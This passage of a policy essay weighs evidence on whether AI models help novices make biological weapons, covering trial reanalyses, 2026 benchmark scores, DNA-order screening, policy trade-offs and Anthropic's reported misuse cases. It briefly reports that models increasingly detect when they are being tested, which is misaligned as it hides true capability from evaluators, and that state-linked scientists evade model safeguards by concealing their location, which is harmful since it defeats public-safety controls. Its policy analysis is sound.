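|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used a plan that could not have worked | 31 |
| Had a workable plan but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Among people with a workable plan, 41% succeeded. If better advice had given all 60 people who requested materials a workable plan, and they had succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned well may also have been better at the practical work. It also covers only one of the three core tasks. But it suggests that wrong advice was a large part of the problem, and newer models can correct that. Rodriguez and colleagues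 found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

How much a better model would help depends partly on how much the work relies on tacit knowledge, which specialists have argued about since long before the trial. A beginner may read that a sample must be handled gently, but people usually learn how gently by ruining samples. If producing a dangerous pathogen depends on many such skills, even perfect written advice will not get a beginner very far.

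Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, makes this case in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. Her main example is a Soviet factory in Kazakhstan that was supposed to produce an anthrax weapon developed in Russia. The staff had detailed instructions and samples, but could not make the weapon until scientists from the original institute came to work beside them. Even then, they needed years to adapt the process to the new site, and the whole effort took five years, although the staff were professionals with a superpower's resources.

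Ouagrham-Gormley also thinks people define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as tips that someone could easily write down. Some of it is spread across a team, so no member has all of it, and some lies in how an organisation divides up work and learns from failure. A lone attacker with a chatbot would have neither kind. Kathleen Vogel's criticism of narrowly technical threat assessments supports this view.

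In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND publication, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that relying on tacit knowledge creates a false sense of security. They examine a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complicated chemistry to build a bomb, and conclude that much of what makes such projects succeed can be put into words. They then questioned three language models from 2024, judged the models' guidance accurate, and concluded that these models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

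This is the right kind of argument against the claim that nobody can learn dangerous skills from text, but a bomb is an imperfect comparison. Olvera notes in *Tacit Knowledge* that a trace of contamination can multiply and ruin the work in biology, which usually doesn't happen in chemistry. Brent and McKelvey also evaluated only what the models wrote, not whether anyone could use it successfully. Active Site gave beginners newer models a few months before the RAND paper appeared, and almost all of the beginners failed.

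The trial is also evidence that at least some skills specialists call tacit are easier to learn than they thought. Five people with little or no experience completed all three core tasks in eight weeks without AI or a teacher. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor.

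Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, explain this by sorting the skills by how long they take to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques within weeks, even without supervision, while learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions takes months or years, and learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They note that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, so basic laboratory competence is not rare.

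Much of the disagreement is about which skills an attacker would need. Jia and colleagues think the simplest kinds of misuse require only basic skills. Ouagrham-Gormley replies, in effect, that after making a pathogen, an attacker must still produce, test and disseminate the weapon, and that each stage has its own difficulties. Her argument is strongest for weapons like the Soviet ones, which had to be produced in bulk and stored. It is weaker for a disease that spreads from person to person, because the attacker does not need to reach every victim. Neither side can set out its full case in public, because that would mean publishing details that could be misused.

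The trial could not settle this, because it tested only part of the problem. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and treated the tasks as separate exercises. A real attacker would have had to organise everything and join the steps, which suggests the trial made success too easy. On the other hand, the participants were paid students with a deadline, while a determined attacker could spend years on the work. Average results can also be misleading, since one exceptionally capable person might be enough to carry out an attack.

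The trial so far supports one of Ouagrham-Gormley's arguments, that non-experts cannot recognise errors in AI advice. Many participants followed bad advice without noticing. But this protection depends on the models making mistakes. As they make fewer, beginners will have less need to recognise them, and only the practical barrier will remain.

### Results for 2026 models

The models in the trial are now several generations old, and scores on the Virology Capabilities Test have kept rising. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) give results for two of OpenAI's flagship models. SecureBio has also tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

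| Who or what took the test | When | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 2025 | About 22% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 44% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | About 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | By September 2026 | About 58% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | About 61% |

GPT-5.5 had already outscored every virologist who took the test, so comparisons with people are no longer much use for measuring further progress. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on a revised version that makes it harder to guess answers from the wording, which suggests that its knowledge is real. SecureBio nevertheless found no sudden leap in ability, and the model did slightly worse than earlier ones on two other biology tests. Its scores leave out questions it refused to answer, and SecureBio measured them with some safeguards switched off, so they reflect what the model knows rather than what an ordinary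 user can get from it.

Tests that are closer to real research produce less impressive results. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from the records of drug and genomics laboratories. They gave AI agents everything the scientists had known at the time and asked what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the criteria. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge but had failed to use it.

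The criteria came from what the laboratories decided, and another choice may sometimes have been just as sensible. Even so, choosing the next experiment is the kind of judgement that Jia and colleagues say takes people years to learn. SecureBio's biologists similarly found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help, but that its judgement was limited and people still had to supply their own. If that is typical, current models may help people who already have good judgement more than they help beginners, as most of the experts interviewed by Transformer feared.

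Developers have begun to test AI on the messier parts of laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI's reason is that older tests use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, while everyday work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes another test, in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out a series of laboratory steps on harmless organisms in a simulation. A simulation can test how well a model plans, but it leaves out the clumsy handling and faulty equipment that made the real trial so hard.

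Automation might eventually remove the need for manual laboratory skill. Olvera, who thinks tacit knowledge is a real barrier today, reports that even the most sceptical specialists she interviewed expected laboratory robots to weaken it. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and run the equipment. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that people still had to build it, restock it and deal with some of the breakdowns. The demonstrations used only DNA and similar molecules, with no living cells, and did not test what a novice could do. For now, the people who run such a laboratory need the expertise instead of the user, and they can refuse a request.

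After seeing the results of the 2025 trial, Parry and colleagues' forecasters predicted that a repeat with newer models would find a 7% success rate with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The forecasters had expected too much of AI in 2025, but their new predictions may be too low. These predictions imply that five years of progress would only about double the 2025 result, while Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis suggests that correct advice alone might nearly double success in one of the tasks. A larger trial with current models would test the predictions directly. If the models' advice is now mostly right and beginners still fail, the case that tacit knowledge is a barrier will be much stronger.

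## How the disagreement shapes policy priorities

Governments have to write rules and budgets without waiting for a larger trial, using estimates that nobody can check, so their priorities depend heavily on what officials believe. Nearly all the specialists who advise them want laboratories to be safer and sellers of synthetic DNA to be more careful, but they disagree about what should come first. Some think that fear of AI is drawing attention away from more likely disasters.

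### Safeguards on AI models and DNA orders

One group wants to make it harder to get help from AI and to buy the materials. This approach makes the most sense if past attackers failed because they lacked ability, as Moulange thinks some of them did. Moulange told Transformer that he expects people to ask AI agents their biology questions, and the agents to run the specialised tools for them. Most of those tools are open source and have no safeguards, so the agent may be the best place to add them.

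AI companies now consult federal officials about dangerous capabilities only if they choose to. Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wants the government to be involved. In Bettelheim and Owens (2026), *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, he says the public needs to know that the most powerful models "are being reviewed for high-end national security risks".

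Checks on DNA orders do not depend on AI companies. Many laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialised firms, and a firm that checks its customers and their orders can stop some attackers, whether their plan came from a chatbot, a textbook or a university course. The checks would therefore be useful even if AI turned out to add little to the danger.

Melissa Hopkins's *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) says the screening of DNA orders has a rare combination of support, from both American parties and the industry. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, alongside Nobel laureates and leaders of companies that make DNA (Foundation for American Innovation, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). The foundation, a think tank,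 helped to organise the letter. Some DNA companies have a commercial reason to sign, because they already pay for screening and compete with firms that do not.

The letter warned of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons would meaningfully erode. Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) quoted this warning in his own letter to the White House science office the same month. "A real possibility" is about as vague as the "serious possibility" in Sherman Kent's 1951 estimate. Such wording makes it easier for people with very different estimates to sign the same letter, but a government can't tell from it how much to spend on the problem.

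Supporters have defined success more precisely. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the goals of the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers would check both orders and customers, 90% would recognise dangerous orders in realistic tests, and legitimate customers would still get their DNA cheaply and easily. Another goal is to keep attackers from knowing which supplier is weakest, since that is the one they look for.

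### Fixing the general gaps first

David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that most ways to reduce biological risk "have nothing to do with AI". Steph Batalis agreed, saying that US biosecurity has such basic gaps that closing them would achieve the most for the money. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) goes further, describing the American system as "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threat.

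This position does not require settling how dangerous AI is. A health department that can trace an outbreak quickly is useful whether the source is a bat virus, a laboratory leak or an attack. Manheim also points out that the first question to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. If the main reason is that few people want to commit it, better AI safeguards will prevent few attacks.

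The disagreement with Moulange and Inglesby is smaller than it looks. Transformer counts DNA checks among the basic gaps and calls them a great place to start. Manheim even suggests leaving the microbiology of infectious diseases out of language models' training data, a stricter safeguard than most AI companies have adopted. He accepts that this would make the models less useful to some researchers, but suspects the trade is worth it.

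"Gaps first" is harder to defend if it means safeguards on AI must wait until the basic gaps are closed. Public health systems take years to rebuild, and legislators have neglected them through many previous warnings, so the safeguards might be delayed indefinitely.

### The case that AI draws an overreaction

In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni assumes the worst about the technology and asks what a disturbed loner would do with an AI system that has no safeguards and will explain how to make a weapon. He thinks such a person would be far more likely to buy a rifle, because a biological attack would still require obtaining a pathogen, handling it safely, spreading it effectively and telling nobody. Mauroni grants that AI could help with the middle of this process, but not much with the beginning or the end.

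He is also unpersuaded that governments or terrorist groups are the problem. States with weapons programmes already have older agents that would serve them well enough, and he challenges those who worry about terrorists to name a group with such ambitions today. He would rather intelligence agencies find the few dangerous people than regulators write rules for AI, and he would fund laboratory security.

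His best argument is about what else the money could buy. He asks how much the US government should spend on a "remote chance of technical extremism" when a future natural pandemic is much more probable and could affect tens of millions of people. Advocates of AI safeguards should answer this question, but they do not always do so.

But Mauroni does not give a probability either, and the more likely danger is not always the better one to spend on, because it also matters how many people each would kill and how much a given sum would reduce the risk. The intelligence work he prefers has a poor record, since American agencies were not following Aum Shinrikyo and missed most of the Soviet programme. The point about the rifle explains why biological attacks are rare, but it does not rule out that someone will carry one out.

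### Separate programmes or shared ones

In *Biodefense blind spot*, Junaid Nabi argues that the US government confuses pandemics with biological weapons. Since 2022, American strategy has treated natural, accidental and deliberate threats as one category, with goals such as having a vaccine within 100 days. Nabi thinks this leaves the country prepared for pathogens that evolve naturally but not for an opponent who designs around its defences. In passages that Mauroni quotes, Nabi contrasts more than $500 million for tracking the genetics of natural pathogens, and almost $10 billion for expanding the national medical stockpile, with the neglect of work such as monitoring suspicious purchases and tracing an attack to its source.

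Mauroni also wants separate programmes, but for nearly the opposite reason. Nabi fears that natural pandemics take money from defence against attacks, while Mauroni fears that the focus on attacks distracts from natural pandemics. Separating the budgets would therefore not settle which of them should grow. Nabi would also consolidate the agencies that work on biodefence, whereas Mauroni would have each specialise.

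Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, and Cassidy Nelson, who works on biosecurity at a British think tank, want to divide the threats more finely still. In another passage that Mauroni quotes, they complain that AI companies concentrate on a lone terrorist with a pandemic virus and give much less attention to states, organised groups, and chemical or non-contagious weapons. Testing a model for one of these threats does not show whether it is safe with respect to the others.

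Planning separately for natural outbreaks and deliberate attacks makes sense for prevention, because the work is different. Monitoring pig farms can detect viruses that might jump between species, while stopping a terrorist takes police work. Separation makes less sense for the response, because doctors seldom know at first whether an outbreak is deliberate. In Oregon in 1984, patients needed treatment immediately, but investigators took about a year to learn that the outbreak was deliberate.

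Some threats would also fall between two separate programmes. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's response to Covid-19, says in Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* that he worries most about an accidental release from a deliberate weapons programme. Nobody would have intended that outbreak, but it would not be natural either. (Jha has since founded a company that aims to detect biological threats, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.)

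### Defending against any pathogen

If nobody can say which threat will come, a government can prepare for all of them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins supports DNA checks but calls them only one tool among many. She wants more resources for vaccines, hospital readiness and other preparations for the next pandemic, whether natural or caused by people, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the new American rules.

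In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, the virologist Jason Kaelber (2026) reaches a similar conclusion but takes AI more seriously than Mauroni does. He argues that people who expect a civilisation-ending supervirus end up justifying destabilising ideas such as bombing data centres, while biologists who dismiss the danger encourage complacency. He thinks AI can already help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses but cannot invent entirely new ones. He would therefore base defence mainly on the ability to fight pandemics of known viruses, and add a few measures specific to AI. He expects little from stronger safeguards on chatbots, because other kinds of AI matter more in biology.

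Kaelber's plan would not defend against every pathogen, and it depends on his judgement that designers will have to start from a known virus. The published evidence fits this judgement so far, since the AI-designed phages were modelled on a natural one. If AI later makes it possible to design viruses that differ much more from natural ones, preparations that do not depend on which virus is spreading, such as clean indoor air and good masks, will become more valuable compared with vaccines for known families.

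A Harvard project led by the former White House homeland security adviser Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall would combine most of these approaches. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) covers prevention, detection, tracing attacks to their source, response and recovery. As the title implies, a country that recovers quickly may also be a less tempting target. AI can also help with defence, and Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) calls for giving these uses at least as much attention as AI's dangers. In July 2026, Google DeepMind announced a programme to help prevent, detect and respond to biological threats.

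Broad defence is expensive, however, and its benefits are easy to overlook because a half-empty hospital ward looks wasteful in a year without a pandemic. A government that adopts this approach must keep paying for it through many such years, which few have managed.

### A worked example

Suppose a government can afford only one of two measures that cost the same. The chance of a natural pandemic is 1% a year. A targeted measure, such as checking DNA orders, would halve the risk of a human-caused pandemic but would not affect the risk of a natural one. A broad measure, such as faster vaccine production, would cut both risks by a fifth. These numbers are invented.

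If the human-caused risk is *h* per cent a year, the targeted measure removes 0.5*h* percentage points and the broad one removes 0.2 × (1 + *h*). The targeted measure therefore removes more risk when *h* is above about 0.67. The experts surveyed in 2025 gave a median of 0.3%, which favours the broad measure, or 1.5% if AI matched top virologists on a test, which favours the targeted one.

| Human-caused risk per year | Targeted measure removes | Broad measure removes | Regret if the government chose wrongly |
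|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.15 points | 0.26 points | 0.11 points |
| 1.5% | 0.75 points | 0.50 points | 0.25 points |

Regret here means how much worse the chosen measure does than the other would have done. If a government picks the targeted measure and the true risk is 0.3%, it gives up 0.11 percentage points of protection a year, which means about one extra pandemic every 900 years. If it picks the broad measure and the true risk is 1.5%, it gives up 0.25 points, which means one extra pandemic every 400 years.

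A government that wants to keep its worst possible regret small would therefore choose the targeted measure. This method is attractive because it doesn't require a view on which estimate is right, but its result depends on which estimates are included. Suppose the low estimate were 0.005% instead of 0.3%, which a quarter of forecasters in the later survey thought was too high or about right, and the high estimate were 1% instead of 1.5%. The worst regret would then be 0.20 points from the targeted measure and 0.10 from the broad one, so the government would choose the broad measure. In this example, regret from the targeted measure can never exceed 0.20 points, however low the human-caused risk is, but regret from the broad measure keeps growing with the highest estimate anyone proposes, which gives whoever proposes it a lot of influence over the choice.

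The usual alternative is to weight each estimate by how likely it is to be right. An official who gives the 1.5% estimate at least a 31% chance of being right, and the 0.3% estimate the remaining probability, should choose the targeted measure. That official can think the lower figure twice as likely as the higher one and still favour the targeted measure, because the choice depends on the weighted average rather than the most likely value. A median estimate of 0.3% from a panel of experts is therefore not enough to decide between the measures if a sizeable minority of the panel think the risk is several times higher.

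The 0.67% threshold is also sensitive to assumptions about the measures and the death toll. If the targeted measure cuts human-caused risk by a third instead of a half, the threshold rises to 1.5%. If the broad measure cuts risks by only a tenth, the threshold falls to 0.25%, and if a human-caused pandemic would kill three times as many people as a natural one, it falls to about 0.22%. In either of these last two cases, the targeted measure is better on both estimates. People who agree about the odds can therefore still disagree about priorities if they make different assumptions about how well the measures work or how many people would die.

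A government can send test orders to DNA companies to find out how many they catch, and it can time how long a factory takes to switch to a new vaccine, but it cannot measure the yearly rate of an event that has never happened. Research into how well these defenses work may therefore help officials set priorities more than another survey about the risk would.

A government can often adopt both measures, because they don't always compete for the same money. DNA companies and their customers bear much of the cost of checks, while taxpayers usually pay for vaccine factories. If neither measure changes the other's effect, together they remove 0.38 points on the lower estimate and 1.1 points on the higher one. Governments face a harder choice over scarce resources, such as the time of legislators and of the few specialists who understand the subject.

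### Acting when harm cannot be ruled out

AI companies faced a similar decision in 2025 and acted without first agreeing on how likely the threat was. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than it had used before. Anthropic had not established that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but it could no longer clearly rule this out. In July, OpenAI took the same kind of precaution with an AI agent.

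The rule reverses the burden of proof by requiring a company to show that a model is safe before leaving protections off. This can be worthwhile even when the harm is unlikely, because the harm could be enormous and safeguards are easier to remove than a pandemic is to undo. Righetti valued the extra deaths in his scenario at about $100 billion a year, so a 1% chance that he is right would justify spending up to $1 billion a year on a safeguard that prevented them all.

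Companies have since extended the rule. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that tests clearly showed the company's 2025 models were well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Anthropic can't give that assurance about its current models, so "out of an abundance of caution" it now restricts a wide range of biological questions on the strongest ones, including questions that ordinary researchers ask.

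The main drawback of filtering biology requests to AI models is that it blocks legitimate users. Suppose a million people use a model for biology and ten of them mean harm. A filter that stops nine of the ten and wrongly blocks 2% of everyone else turns away about 20,000 legitimate users, or more than 2,000 for each harmful user it stops. This may still be worthwhile if one of the nine would have started an epidemic and the legitimate users lose only an afternoon. But the filter does more harm than good if all nine would have failed anyway and some of the 20,000 were developing treatments. Kaelber thinks the tools are on track to deliver cures before they do harm, and that anyone who wants to slow them down should take this into account.

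Anthropic's answer is to give verified scientists fuller access. This would let many of the blocked users resume their work, and NTI has recommended a similar system for biological design tools. Verification works best for people a company can easily check. A researcher at a famous university can prove who she is more easily than a student in a country the company does not serve.

Taken literally, the rule would also justify restrictions on every future model, because nobody can prove that a capable model will never help anyone do harm. Even reassuring evidence is getting harder to gather. Transformer reports that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so a poor score may not reflect what they can do. The rule is also one-sided, because it ignores the harm a restriction might do, such as delaying a vaccine, which nobody can rule out either. A company or government that uses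 the rule sensibly has to estimate, at least roughly, how likely the harm is and consider how large the precaution's downsides are.

### Five cases, two readings

In September 2026 Anthropic published some of the first evidence from real use. It described five cases, found between December 2025 and August 2026, in which people had used its models for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Three cases involved viruses and two involved toxins. The users were working scientists who had concealed their locations because Anthropic does not offer its models in their regions. The company banned the accounts and withheld the names of the scientists' institutions and countries. It did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

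People who already thought AI was dangerous found support in this, and so could people who did not.

| What Anthropic reported | An alarmed reading | A reassured reading |
|---|---|---|
| Several users had links to state research programmes | Governments may already be using AI for weapons | The same research can lead to vaccines and medicines |
| Filters blocked one user's requests and limited another to the weakest models | Determined people keep trying | The safeguards worked |
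| Filters largely let the other three cases through | Useful help reached people whom the company later banned | The filters were designed to stop novices from making known weapons, which these users were not doing |
| A search of 30 days' activity linked to adversarial states found about 35 research efforts | The five cases are part of something larger | Most of the 35 were ordinary civilian science |

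Some news coverage favored one side. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that researchers had used the models to develop such weapons, which is more than Anthropic claimed. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who had read the findings before their release, called them "chilling examples". Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, was more guarded, calling it "an incredibly nuanced situation" in Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. Anthropic concluded that the cases were not evidence that an AI-enabled biological threat was imminent, but that researchers linked to states of concern routinely evade its controls.

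The cases are weak evidence of how large the danger is. Many scientists use AI, and some of them study dangerous pathogens, so a company that looked hard would probably find cases like these whether the risk of an AI-enabled pandemic was high or low. Anthropic also chose the most notable examples, and it can see only what people do with its own models. Clear signs that a user intended to kill people would have been much stronger evidence, as would a case in which the model helped someone solve a problem they had been unable to solve. In one of the virus cases, Anthropic judged that its model had given mainly clerical help.

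The disclosure is more informative about who the users are. All five cases involved trained scientists, and several had state support, whereas public debate has concentrated on amateurs using chatbots. This fits Hersman and Nelson's complaint about AI companies' priorities. It also makes filtering difficult, because an expert's question about a virus looks much the same whether its purpose is harmful or legitimate.

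### Triggers agreed in advance

In *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) thinks that officials most need to know what the AI could and could not help each person do, and that both readings of the five cases miss this. He proposes that governments decide in advance which observations would show that the danger has grown and how they will respond.

In 2023, H5N1 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. If the virus had begun to spread between people, the government would have had to commit billions of dollars within days. Panjabi's team had already agreed that sustained spread from person to person would be the signal to act. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with data from earlier years, found no unexpected rise, and did not wake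 the president. Panjabi learned the value of agreeing on a signal in advance, which helped his team avoid both dismissing a real emergency and declaring a false one.

In October 2026 he proposed three such triggers for AI and biology.

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgement | Independent evaluators test models before release |
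| Someone orders a worrying AI-generated sequence or runs it through an automated laboratory | Developers build watermarks and tracing into biological design tools |
| Proof that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Governments expand checks at DNA companies, automated laboratories and makers of DNA-printing machines |

Panjabi deliberately excluded an AI model answering a dangerous question from his triggers. AI had passed the virologists' written test in 2025, and forecasters' estimates were no higher afterwards. His triggers concern the step from the computer to the laboratory, where the evidence is weakest and a change would matter most.

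Triggers have an advantage over arguing about the odds, because people who disagree about how large the threat is now can still agree on what would change their minds. Mauroni could accept Panjabi's third trigger and still think the danger is exaggerated today. Committing to triggers beforehand also makes it harder to explain away unwelcome evidence, as analysts did when searches for Iraq's mobile laboratories failed.

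As written, though, the triggers leave room for the same dispute. "Greatly reduced" is vague. It is also debatable whether the first trigger has already been met, because the novices who outscored experts in the study by Zhang and colleagues did so only on computer-based tasks.

The paired actions of independent testing and tracing would also have to be in place before the events that are supposed to trigger them. Without independent testing, officials may never learn that a novice has solved an expert's problem, and without tracing they may not know that AI generated a sequence. Panjabi seems to want both measures soon anyway, so they work better as things to do now than as responses to hold in reserve.

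A numerical threshold would help governments decide when to shift spending. Parry and colleagues' forecasters said they would raise their estimate of the yearly risk to 0.7% if 25% of beginners completed the laboratory tasks with AI and 5% did so without it. That is just above the 0.67% at which the targeted measure becomes the better choice in the worked example. A government that accepted those inputs could announce that, if a trial of a stated size produced this result, it would direct its next increase in spending to targeted safeguards instead of broad defence. The 2025 trial would not have triggered that change.

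Triggers work better for natural outbreaks, such as H5N1, than for deliberate attacks, because an attacker can hide from investigators and there might be no clear sign of an attack until the epidemic has begun. A government would therefore be unwise to make every precaution wait for a trigger. It can combine the two rules by taking inexpensive precautions while harm cannot be ruled out and having more expensive ones ready for when the agreed evidence arrives.

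### American rules and spending in late 2026

Federal policy on AI models is still voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, promising internal controls, independent assessments and board oversight, covering risks that include biosecurity. Panjabi objects that the companies still largely decide for themselves what the safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

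Checks on DNA orders have gone further, though slowly. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes more than two decades of "reactive steps" by companies and the government. In April 2024 the White House made federal research funding conditional on using suppliers that check orders (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). In May 2025 a new executive order gave agencies a deadline to revise or replace those rules. The deadline passed without a replacement, and in early 2026 Transformer reported that nobody was required to check orders.

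The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research may buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that print it, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, check orders with software approved by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and a violation can count against their whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

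The policy does not cover private companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals who take no federal money. This gap matters because the policy is meant to stop attackers, who are not especially likely to have federal funding. According to 王, Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomes the policy and hopes it will lead suppliers to check all their customers. Hopkins suggests that access to the American market could lead foreign suppliers to adopt the checks too. Neither outcome is certain, because a supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to pay for the checks.

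Two bipartisan bills, one in each chamber of Congress, could extend the checks to the whole market. A law would also last longer than the present policy, which a future administration could change. NTI wants Congress to merge the bills and pass the result early in the session that begins in January 2027. Panjabi noted in October that the Senate bill had not moved since January.

Funding is the other weak point. NIST has to write the standards, approve the software and test the suppliers, but only "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified checks real progress but was unsure whether the money would arrive in time. Esvelt expects biosafety officers at research institutions to have a heavy workload.

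Broad defence has been losing capacity while the rules on DNA have grown stricter. Transformer reports that the Trump administration laid off nearly a quarter of the staff of the Department of Health and Human Services in 2025, which greatly reduced what the CDC and the National Institutes of Health could do. These cuts do not follow from any of the positions in the debate. Mauroni wants more attention to natural pandemics, Manheim and Batalis want the basic gaps closed, and Gronvall wants better-prepared hospitals.

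The department told Axios that the country "remains fully equipped to respond to emerging public health threats", and cited its handling of a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship and an Ebola emergency in Africa. These examples show that it still responds to outbreaks, but doctors had known both viruses for decades, and neither outbreak tested how the department would cope with a new virus that spreads as easily as influenza.
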